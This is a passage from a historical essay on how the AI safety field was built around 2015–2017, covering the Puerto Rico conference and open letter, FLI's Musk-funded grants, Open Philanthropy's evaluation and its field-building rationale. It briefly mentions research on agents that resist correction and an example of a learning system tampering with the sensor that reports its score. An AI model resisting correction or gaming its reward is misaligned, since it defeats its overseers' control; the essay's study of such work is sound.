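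"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term half of its agenda by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy because the chance of a fire is more than negligible, even if it is low. Few people, it argued, could confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, given that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reply to someone who thinks human-level AI very unlikely, but not to someone who thinks the work premature, because research from 2015 might not fit the system that people eventually build, whereas a fire policy pays out however the fire starts.

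Russell and colleagues discussed superintelligence at the very end of the document's long-term half, mostly by quoting others. They quoted a panel on the long-term future of AI that AAAI had convened in 2008–09, whose members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on it. Yet at least eight of the document's 85 or so references are to papers by MIRI researchers. These citations raised MIRI's standing, as few academics had previously wanted to cite its work.

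Russell and colleagues offered much less to people who trained neural networks. They mentioned neural networks by name in only one sentence, about existing efforts to verify them. They did not rank their priorities, and few of their suggestions were experiments that a graduate student could start the following week.

### Signatures and Musk's ten million dollars

More than 70 people had signed the letter by the day of its release, according to the announcement from Cambridge's CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total soon passed 5,000. AAAI reprinted the letter in its magazine, where an editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) counted nearly 7,000 names, including many of the society's Fellows. The total eventually reached 11,251. The early names and the reprint are better evidence of legitimacy than the later totals,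 which mainly show that the letter spread, since anyone could agree with it.

Some news outlets treated the letter as a warning anyway. A Popular Science reporter found it remarkably even-handed and complained that CNET and the BBC had made it sound ominous.

On 15 January, soon after the conference, FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for a worldwide research programme, about ten times the annual budget of either MIRI or FHI. Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to subjects such as law and economics (CSER 2015). FLI then invited researchers to apply for grants.

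Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reported Musk's reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This was a generous reading of the letter, which doesn't contain the word "safety". His remark also suggests how researchers' legitimacy can help attract funding, since a donor who was no expert could point to people who were. Musk was already worried about AI before the conference. He had warned about it publicly and was an adviser to the Cambridge centre. He might well have given something to AI safety anyway, and the conference more plausibly affected when he gave, to whom, and how easily he could defend the gift.

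### Did it change anyone's mind?

Nate Soares, who had become MIRI's executive director by the time he wrote about the conference, called it the turning point of the year. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, published in July 2015, he recalled getting off the plane prepared to argue with people who denied that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead, he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead".

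FLI made a stronger claim in *2015*, its review of the year. Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". The first group is AI researchers in general, while "everyone" refers to the people at the conference, whom the organisers had selected.

Besides the 20 people from the four institutes, at least six of the 24 from mainstream AI had thought about the subject before, not counting Hassabis and others who had helped to plan the conference. Russell had co-written the article in The Independent the previous May. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London had just finished a book called *The Technological Singularity*. Shanahan and the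 cognitive scientist Margaret Boden were advisers to the Cambridge centre. Nicholas Hay, one of Russell's doctoral students, had long been interested in systems that learn to share human values.

The claim about signatures is better supported. FLI's published selection of prominent signatories includes 21 of the 24. The selection is incomplete, so the other three (Sutton, Nancy Chang of Google and Tomaso Poggio of MIT) may have signed too. The names do not show how many signed before leaving Puerto Rico. The count of about 70 early signatures does not show this either, because some, such as Hawking's and Norvig's, came from people not on the list of participants.

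Even if all of them signed, their signatures would be weak evidence that they were worried. If half of a group of researchers were seriously concerned about superintelligence, and 95 per cent of the concerned and 85 per cent of the unconcerned would sign, a signature would raise the chance that a researcher was concerned from 50 per cent to about 53. These percentages are invented, but some sceptics did sign, including Bengio and Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious who had spoken at the conference. In March, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) quoted Bengio's fear that "crazy people" who believed in extreme danger might attack AI researchers. George told the magazine that researchers were obliged to teach the public "the difference between Hollywood and reality".

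Some researchers outside the conference were openly dismissive. Less than three weeks after FLI released the letter, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the idea of superintelligent machines enslaving or destroying humanity "purely science fiction". According to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015), he cited the limits of computing power and the mathematical difficulty of the problems involved in human intelligence. He still welcomed open discussion of the subject.

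The enthusiastic first-hand accounts also come from people who already worked on AI safety. Soares wrote his the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser, and he thanked MIRI's donors for making the year's progress possible. Dewey's reaction, in the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), matches FHI's announcement almost word for word, so it is closer to a press statement than a recollection. Sandberg's account is more specific and therefore more useful. He saw no big split between people who worked on AI and people who worked on its safety, and thought the gap might be wider between those who studied distant, theoretical problems and those who dealt with current systems.

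The conference probably did more to make AI safety a legitimate concern than to change what researchers believed. The presidents of two leading AI organisations had put their names beside Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, which made it easier for other researchers to do the same without having to agree with either man about superintelligence. Some of this acceptance would have come without the conference. AAAI held its first workshop on AI and ethics later that January, and its organisers must have planned it before the San Juan meeting.

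### Later views of the conference

Soares expected some people to eventually see Puerto Rico as the birthplace of AI alignment, his term for the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Two years later, CSER (2017) called the conference a "landmark" when reporting on its sequel at Asilomar in California.

FLI no longer seeks wording that nearly everyone can accept. In 2025 it published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose more than 134,000 signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. If FLI had proposed that text in San Juan in 2015, it would probably have lost most of the AI researchers whose names made the original letter worth publishing.

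## The Future of Life Institute's research grants, 2015–2018

In January 2015, after Musk had promised $10 million, FLI issued an open request for research proposals (RFP). According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the grants were the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Accepting one would commit researchers to doing some of that work, which signing the open letter had not.

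### The call

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set out the terms for the first round, in which FLI planned to give away about $6 million. Small teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, and anyone who wanted to found a research centre on AI policy could ask for up to $1.5 million. FLI would fund work to make AI more robust or beneficial, but not work to make it more capable. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI, explained the difference using the example of a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and a safety engineer makes sure it doesn't blow up (Vanian, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, 2015).

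FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to greatly exceed its current abilities. Work on near-term problems also qualified if it was likely to be a first step towards long-term solutions, as in the research priorities document. Applicants did not need to have published on the subject, because FLI wanted to encourage researchers to enter new areas. Reviewers would consider, among other things, whether a project might open up new lines of research and what the grant might do for someone's career, both of which were field-building criteria, although FLI didn't use the term.

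*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the largest society of computer scientists, reported the call for proposals, and *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, encouraged effective altruists to apply.

FLI wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone. It expected that good candidates for its grants would generally not be good candidates for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of computer science, or DARPA, which funds research for the US military.

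### Two rounds of review

Nearly 300 applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV by the deadline of 1 March 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their requests at $105 million in total, an average of about $350,000. A panel screened the summaries and invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Sixteen experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, a panel met in late June to choose the winners, and FLI announced the 37 winners on 1 July. About one application in eight succeeded, and the winners received roughly 6 per cent of the total requested.

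Open Philanthropy joined as a funder partway through. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, who also joined the review panel. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and at the June meeting it settled on $1,186,000.

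Open Philanthropy's extra money also made it possible to fund short projects without leaving part of Musk's $6 million unspent. FLI had to spend Musk's money at $2 million a year for three years. If it had given half of the first year's money to one-year projects and half to three-year projects, the three-year projects would have used only $1 million in each of the next two years, leaving $2 million that FLI could not spend. Lempel also helped to rearrange other budgets to last three years, and he thought about ten projects would have lost something if he hadn't.

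GiveWell was impressed by the applications and the panel's decisions but thought the process was too hurried. Some applicants did not know what kinds of research were eligible. FLI also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000, which was below the range it had originally advertised, were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork. They stayed in, but others with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. GiveWell suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that this might help explain why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning.

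Judging by their published summaries, only two of the funded projects centred on deep learning, and together they received about 2 per cent of the money. That was a serious gap in a programme meant to reach machine-learning researchers.

### Who got the money

FLI has variously given the total as $6.5 million, about $7 million and $7.1 million. The 37 amounts in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. Sorting the awards by their titles and summaries gives a rough comparison with what FLI had planned:

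| Area | Planned share | Awards | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
| Policy and strategy | 20% | 4 | $1.77 million | 26% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 4 | $0.46 million | 7% |
| Education and conferences | 15% | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

At least seven of the 37 lead grantees had been at the Puerto Rico conference, including Russell, Dietterich, Rossi and Selman.

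The largest award by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy. The proposal, in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, argued that governments had often made policy for powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after they were in use. It added that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to carry out, so people had to develop them in advance. By late 2016 the centre had held two workshops, including one with exercises in which participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda. Bostrom had also written a report on what would follow if AI developers shared their work openly.

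Russell received $342,727, the largest award for a research project. His group started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behavior. This can go wrong because people often fail to get what they want. For example, people have not cured cancer, but a machine should not infer that they don't want to. The group's solution, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore does best by learning what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's doctoral students, was the lead author of a paper on the method at NIPS, one of the two main machine-learning conferences.

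Dietterich's $200,000 project was closer to everyday machine learning. A typical AI system chooses the action with the best expected result, according to its model of the world. If the model leaves out something important, the system may make a terrible choice with great confidence. Dietterich planned to have the system check how unusual its situation was compared with its past data. It would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the best remaining one. If it was too unsure, it would ask a person for help. Dietterich was still president of AAAI, and in February 2016 he gave his presidential address on how to make AI robust. Hundreds of AI researchers who had never applied to FLI would have heard about the problem from him.

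FLI also funded researchers who disagreed about how to do safety research. MIRI received $250,000 to look for mathematical foundations and to build toy models, such as an agent that has no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting it. In its proposal, MIRI compared this to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket to reach space. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, received $196,650 for nearly the opposite approach. He argued in his proposal that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines needed such unrealistic assumptions that they ended up "not proving much at all". He wanted to let such machines change themselves in very small, reversible steps and to test each step against experience.

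Funding both approaches made sense if nobody knew which would work. GiveWell had hoped for this variety because it thought it was too early to be confident about any direction. But it also made the programme harder to judge, because the winners shared few methods or standards of success.

### What $60,000 a year buys

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme two years later and was surprised by how cheap the projects were. Many lasted three years and cost about $60,000 a year on average, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

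The published amounts support this figure, but only if they include the strategy centre. If every award lasted three years, the average was

$6,704,830 ÷ 37 ÷ 3 ≈ $60,400 a year.

Without the centre, it falls to about $48,200. The median research project received about $130,000, or $43,000 a year over three years. Some projects were shorter and so had more to spend each year. For example, Adrian Weller of Cambridge received $50,000 for a one-year study of AI systems that police one another.

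Universities take part of most grants to cover buildings and administration, but FLI limited this to 15 per cent. If a university added 15 per cent to the direct costs, a $60,000 budget left about $52,000 for research. That would cover most of the cost of a doctoral student, or a professor's summer salary and some travel, but probably not a full-time postdoctoral researcher. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that one of the smaller awards, $49,310, would fund about another year of a part-time researcher's work on her project, which studies when advanced AI might arrive.

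If a doctoral student costs at least $60,000 a year, the programme could have supported at most 37 students for three years. It supported fewer because much of the money went to other things. FLI had reduced the average grant to fund more projects, which worried some applicants. It also had to pay its three-year grants as a series of one-year grants because of how it received its own funding, which made it harder for grantees to plan and hire.

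FLI was therefore paying for a small part of many researchers' time. This was a reasonable way to make the subject respectable in many university departments at once, but a less promising way to produce full-time specialists, who need several years of secure funding.

### Forty-three papers and 87 workshops

By FLI's count, the programme led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees organised or took part in 87 workshops. The paper count probably comes from FLI's published list of papers, which also has 43 entries. If so, it overstates the number of peer-reviewed papers, because at least five entries are technical reports, working papers or preprints. One of those dates from 2013, two years before FLI awarded any grants. Another seven entries are workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review than main conference papers. But four entries appeared at NIPS or ICML, the machine learning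 conferences where the programme most needed to be noticed.

The workshop count is even harder to interpret, because it includes events where a grantee only took part. FLI's list of grantees' talks and appearances includes several TEDx talks and two blockchain workshops.

A few of the events brought together people who might not have met otherwise. In 2016, MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Russell and two Berkeley colleagues taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI", and Owain Evans, a grantee at Oxford, wrote an online textbook to explain inverse reinforcement learning to other researchers. These activities probably helped recruitment more than most of the papers did, because they gave students a way to enter the field.

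### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

The most detailed assessment of the programme is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, published when the projects were about a year and a half old. It was not an independent review, because Open Philanthropy had paid for about a sixth of the programme. Dewey, whose judgements appear throughout, had also helped FLI run the call before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

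There were also personal connections, which GiveWell had disclosed in 2015. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in decisions about Open Philanthropy's grant. Soares, the head of MIRI, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and two of the winning proposals came from MIRI.

Open Philanthropy sorted many of the awards into groups:

| Open Philanthropy's judgement | Awards |
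|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the RFP | 9 |
| Policy and strategy projects it would probably not have funded, some of which might have happened anyway | 6 |
| Effective altruist groups or individuals who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway | 8 |
| Training programmes in reasoning skills, which it later funded separately | 2 |

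Because some of these groups may overlap, they include at most 29 of the 37 awards, leaving at least eight without a judgement. Open Philanthropy was clearly enthusiastic about 13 research projects, roughly a third of the programme. It had low confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It also avoided naming most of them, to protect the grantees' reputations, so outsiders can't check whether the four best projects helped the field grow.

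According to the evaluation, Amodei argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and ten of them advanced. Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that these ten would not have advanced without him. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected at least four others, and the remaining two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had been useful. The grants suggest that the first round would otherwise have missed some good applications, but they don't show that the research turned out well.

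About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. This fits the size of its grant, $1,186,000, which would cover about eight research projects at the average of $149,000 each. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving other projects less, so Open Philanthropy was probably responsible for fewer than eight. Based on the grantees' first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight had gone fairly well and that two had made less progress than expected.

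Open Philanthropy believed that the programme as a whole had led researchers in neighbouring fields to think about what they might do on safety and had made the subject seem more legitimate, but it could not tell how large these benefits were. It thought its own money had probably added relatively little to them, because FLI would have gone ahead without it. Lempel considered the grant worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

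These modest conclusions are more believable than the favourable ones because a funder has little reason to understate its own achievements. Open Philanthropy had no obvious motive, for example, to say that eight awards went to people who might well have done the same work anyway.

### Relabelled research

Open Philanthropy also became "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that are labelled AI safety but do not try to identify or solve open problems in the field. A researcher who already works on proving programs correct, for example, can describe the next stage of that work as AI safety, accept a grant and carry on as before.

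FLI's call left researchers plenty of room to relabel existing work as AI safety. Any project that made AI more robust or beneficial could qualify, and verification and computer security were established subjects long before anyone thought of them as AI safety. The small awards probably made the problem worse, because $50,000 a year is unlikely to persuade a professor to change direction but is still welcome to one who can carry on with the same work.

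Relabelling is difficult to spot from the outside. Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford received $250,000 and published papers on probabilistic inference, including how to estimate the number of solutions to a very large logical problem. Those papers would have fitted easily into an ordinary research programme, but Ermon's proposal gave a reason to connect them with safety. A self-driving car has to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, and the faster ways to estimate such chances usually have no guaranteed limit on their error. GiveWell had singled out his project as an example of research it wanted to see. The papers may well be useful for safety, but his group might have written them even without FLI's grant.

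Relabelling existing work as AI safety weakens claims about recruitment most. If 20 of the 32 research projects had been relabelled (an invented figure), FLI would have appeared to bring 32 projects into the field but brought in only 12. Relabelling does less damage to the field's legitimacy, because a student may find it easier to work on AI safety if a respected professor already uses the term. It could harm the field's norms, since the term may come to mean whatever people were already doing.

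FLI's panel was supposed to rank the final proposals, so someone could have measured the problem by comparing the later papers of applicants who narrowly won a grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. The comparison would have been rough, with perhaps eight projects in each group.

### Did the government funders follow?

The programme might also have influenced much larger funders. On 28 August 2015, eight weeks after FLI announced its winners, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited computer scientists to propose research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, within an existing programme called Robust Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell had pressed for NSF to include some language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at NSF, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter,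 but it did not know whether the grants had played any part. Any influence on NSF therefore seems to have come mostly from Russell and the open letter.

The connection with DARPA is more speculative. In August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) described to applicants a new DARPA programme to build learning systems that can explain themselves to their users. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was already using $200,000 from FLI to work on robots that explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy thought the DARPA programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's call, but admitted it had no specific evidence. DARPA also had good reasons of its own for the programme, since soldiers and analysts need to know when to trust a machine.

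Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence on government calls for research proposals than it had expected. Even a little influence could be valuable, because NSF alone spends billions of dollars a year on research. If FLI did help change what government agencies funded, it also weakened one of the assumptions behind its own programme, that these agencies would rarely fund this kind of work.

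Open Philanthropy later took a more direct route by partnering with NSF and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for research on the safety of AI systems that learn.

### The second round and the grantees' later careers

FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million of its programme on the areas that seemed most promising after the first round (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to help it run a call for technical research on the risks of advanced AI. In 2018, FLI awarded about $2 million to ten projects, this time asking specifically for work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Ermon and Evans won grants in both rounds.

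Several of the 2015 grantees became well known in AI safety. Paul Christiano received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human overseer would have done, without needing approval for each step. He later worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Evans, whose first project was about learning what people want when they procrastinate and make mistakes, later founded the research group Truthful AI. Grace's AI Impacts ran large surveys of machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer school for gifted teenagers and helped to organise a workshop at ICML in 2016, which Open Philanthropy thought was good for the field. He became a professor at Berkeley. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute, FHI, in April 2024.

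All of these people were already interested in AI safety before FLI funded them. Their careers suggest that the panel chose well, but are poor evidence that the grants recruited anyone. Hadfield-Menell, a more interesting case, was still a doctoral student when Russell won his grant. He later became a professor at MIT, where he works on alignment and supervises his own students. But Russell was writing about the risks of AI before the Puerto Rico conference, and might have steered Hadfield-Menell towards the subject without FLI's help.

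## Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding a field

Open Philanthropy had paid for about a sixth of FLI's first round of grants, and less than a year later it decided to do much more. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who led Open Philanthropy, explained why in a blog post subtitled "The Philanthropic Opportunity". He planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year and commit more of his senior colleagues' time to them than to any other cause. Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money, so this was a serious commitment even without large grants.

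Karnofsky described the decision as hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will achieve little in exchange for the chance that a few will achieve an enormous amount. He judged causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much difference more effort could make).

### Large stakes and few funders

Karnofsky was mainly interested in transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy defined as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that someone would develop it within 20 years. He was moderately confident of that figure, and highly confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent.

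He expected AI to do more good than harm. But a technology that powerful could help a dictator or a terrorist, or cause a global catastrophe by accident. He thought such an accident was fairly unlikely, because he expected people to take precautions. Still, it was perhaps likely enough to matter a great deal, given the harm it would do. He gave less priority to job losses, which would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

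This is an argument from expected value, meaning the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a cause has a one in ten chance of mattering within 20 years, its stakes must be more than ten times those of a cause that certainly matters for it to have the higher expected value, other things being equal. Karnofsky compared AI with Open Philanthropy's work on US policy and thought AI's higher stakes more than made up for the 10 per cent probability. He did not put a number on the stakes, though, and the argument also depends on how likely transformative AI is to be dangerous and how likely Open Philanthropy's grants are to make it less so.

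Karnofsky thought that a 20-year timeline for transformative AI was urgent for a philanthropist. Many past philanthropic successes had taken a very long time to produce results, especially when the funder mainly supported the gradual growth of a field. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but would have given it lower priority.

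On neglectedness, Karnofsky observed that AI research was large and well funded but that little of it was about reducing these risks. Musk was now putting his time and money into OpenAI, a new non-profit AI laboratory, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on that scale. Karnofsky admitted that this part of the case was very uncertain, because several rich AI companies had expressed an interest in safety and might end up doing everything that Open Philanthropy wanted to pay for.

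### Where field-building came in

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and he thought working on the risks of something so distant and poorly understood could easily be futile. He had also given a lot of weight to the sceptics' argument that technical work done at the time would almost certainly be irrelevant.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The argument is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and he now thought there was a real chance that it would. He had also talked to more people about open technical problems, and had come to believe there was substantial work worth doing however long transformative AI took to arrive.

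Karnofsky also wrote that Open Philanthropy's main near-term aim was to get more people, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds, thinking about how to reduce the risks. Even if the research it funded turned out to be useless, he argued, helping the field grow could be useful. But he added that Open Philanthropy would do this best "if the people we support are doing good and plausibly useful work".

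The qualification matters. Let *q* be the chance that a project's results prove useful, *R* the value of those results and *F* the value of the people and experience that the project adds to the field. The project is then worth

*q* × *R* + *F*

In Karnofsky's view, *F* depends on *q*. If *F* were fixed, a funder could justify almost any project that brought someone into the field, even with *q* close to zero. But he thought it would be difficult to build a community of researchers without concrete technical problems for them to work on, and good researchers have little reason to join a field whose work looks pointless. So field-building gave Open Philanthropy a second reason to fund work that already looked promising, and some protection if the results came to nothing, but not a reason to fund everyone who wanted to work on AI safety.

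The argument is still hard to test, because the funder can say that even a project with no useful results helped the field. Testing it requires defining failure in advance, and the May 2016 post contained little about that beyond a promise to review progress in about a year.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

The change of view on tractability was part of a longer shift, which Karnofsky described later in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 he first met people who worried about AI. He found their ideas fascinating and could follow the basic logic, but he was struck by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He assumed that any topic so important would have a community of experts somewhere, and that if they were silent, they probably had a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to make it.

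In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI. In it, his best guess at the counterargument was that people might build AI as a "tool" that answers questions and leaves humans to act on the answers, in which case there would be no "agent" to lose control of.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was much like MIRI's, so he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky did not see any AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field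 gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from Puerto Rico persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He did not count the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, because it was too broad.

This reasoning seems right. Silence is evidence of a good counterargument only if researchers who have one are more likely to stay silent than researchers who have never thought about the question. Karnofsky had learned that most researchers had never thought about it, so their silence was now little evidence either way. That removed a reason to dismiss the risk, but it did not show that the risk was large.

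Karnofsky concluded that no existing academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks mixed technical and social questions that did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. This strengthened the case for building a field. A funder who wants advice on malaria can ask malaria researchers, but Open Philanthropy would have to help develop the experts it wanted to consult. It also meant that hardly anyone independent could tell him if he was wrong.

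Karnofsky had also changed his mind about feedback. In 2007 he had thought that good ideas come mostly from trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting, which is nearly impossible when the outcome is decades away. But when Open Philanthropy looked into the history of philanthropy, starting with 100 claimed successes, many had involved less of this than he expected and had ended up close to the funder's original vision. Claimed successes are a biased sample, but he doubted that bias was the whole explanation, since many of the successes came from a very small number of large foundations. He still thought feedback was very valuable, but he no longer thought a project was hopeless without it.

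### Twenty-five conversations

In about the two months before the May 2016 post, Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether researchers it did not know well would object to its plans. It asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time Karnofsky published. About three-quarters were with established academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

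Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI, and most of those with views seemed generally supportive. The conversations made him slightly more positive about the cause.

"Slightly" was about right. To its credit, Open Philanthropy had made a particular effort to find sceptics, but it spoke to only a couple of highly sceptical researchers. A few prominent people it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. If "a couple" means two, they made up 8 per cent of the 25 people it spoke to. If all ten people in the missing conversations were highly sceptical too, the share would be 12 of 35, or 34 per cent. The true share was probably in between, as some of the ten may not have found a time yet.

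Open Philanthropy also tended to reach researchers through friends of friends, and its position as a possible funder may have made them more polite. The conversations were confidential, so nobody else can check Karnofsky's summary of them. They are decent evidence that a funder could discuss AI safety with machine-learning researchers in 2016 without ridicule, but poor evidence of what researchers in general believed.

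### Two worlds

Daniel Dewey, who had run FLI's call for proposals, was by 2017 in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk to effective altruists, put field-building at the centre of the strategy. Dewey asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as something of a surprise, and few people have spent much of their career thinking about how to make it go well. In the other, people have been making careers of this for a while. They include some of the best researchers in machine learning and policy, who work in established fields and criticise one another's work. Dewey thought a good outcome was a lot more likely in the second world, so Open Philanthropy would try to make these fields larger and better.

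The second world seems clearly preferable, but the value of a grant is roughly how much it changes the probability of that world, multiplied by how much better that world is. Dewey's comparison addresses how much better it is, but not the change in probability, which depends on whether the people would have joined the field anyway as AI improved.

Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 per cent, and Open Philanthropy increasingly thought that it could make the biggest difference if AI came that early. He argued that field-building was still among the best things to do in that case, despite the time it takes to build a profession, because it could start with doctoral students who already had many of the right skills. This argument is reasonable for technical research, since a student who began a doctorate in 2017 could expect to finish in the early 2020s, well before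 2036.

Dewey was much less sure about strategy, meaning the study of what governments and companies should do as transformative AI approaches. A good strategist would need to know about geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and no academic department trained people in all three. He said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", and its grants there were scattered and experimental. Machine learning departments, by contrast, were already full of people who could do technical safety research if they wanted to. They lacked professors to host interested students, students to interest the professors, and workshops where both could meet, and it is hard to get any of these without the others.

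Dewey also thought that little would be lost if the technical problems turned out to be easy. The field would then not have been urgently needed, but he said that having built it "seems pretty good". This leaves out what the same money and people could have done elsewhere, and the possibility that a field could entrench a bad approach. In the life sciences, for example, established stars seem to have discouraged outsiders with different ideas.

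### Counting people instead of results

Dewey's second reason to aim at field growth was that Open Philanthropy could measure it. A funder can track how fields grow and compare that with what it has been doing, whereas nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future to see which grants helped. Dewey conceded that field growth might not be the right goal, but said it at least gave Open Philanthropy something to track.

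If Open Philanthropy funded students, professors and workshops for years and the field did not grow, the strategy would have failed. Success is harder to recognise, because a field can grow without getting better. Suppose a field has 40 researchers and half of them work on problems that matter for advanced AI. Five years later it has 120 researchers, but only 15 per cent work on those problems. The field has tripled in size, but the number of people doing useful work has fallen from 20 to 18.

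Open Philanthropy had reason to worry about this because relabelled research, a concern in its review of FLI's grants, also adds to the count.

In May 2016 Karnofsky had described a similar failure in AI, in which a system that learns to maximise a score might eventually tamper with the sensor that reports it, and tests might not reveal this in advance. A funder that judges itself by headcount has a milder version of this problem, because it can raise the number by attracting whoever is easiest to attract. Dewey did say that he wanted quality as well as size, and in the better world he described, researchers criticise one another's work. That suggests a way to measure quality. A funder could read a sample of papers and check whether later researchers used or refuted them, which would take longer than counting names but would be a much better test.

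### What happened to other young fields

Karnofsky had planned a study of how philanthropists had helped earlier technical fields. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had become an analyst at Open Philanthropy, carried it out. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) described eight cases, including social movements as well as academic subjects. It appeared more than a year after Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority, so it was more a check on the strategy than the original reason for it.

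His main finding was that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build up a young field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals, and that these often work. But funders contributed much more to the growth in some cases than in others.

| Field | What funders or founders did | What happened | Difficulty in drawing a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
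| Bioethics | Gave about $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, largely for research centres | By 1984, 84% of US medical schools required an ethics course | Doctors had neglected the subject |
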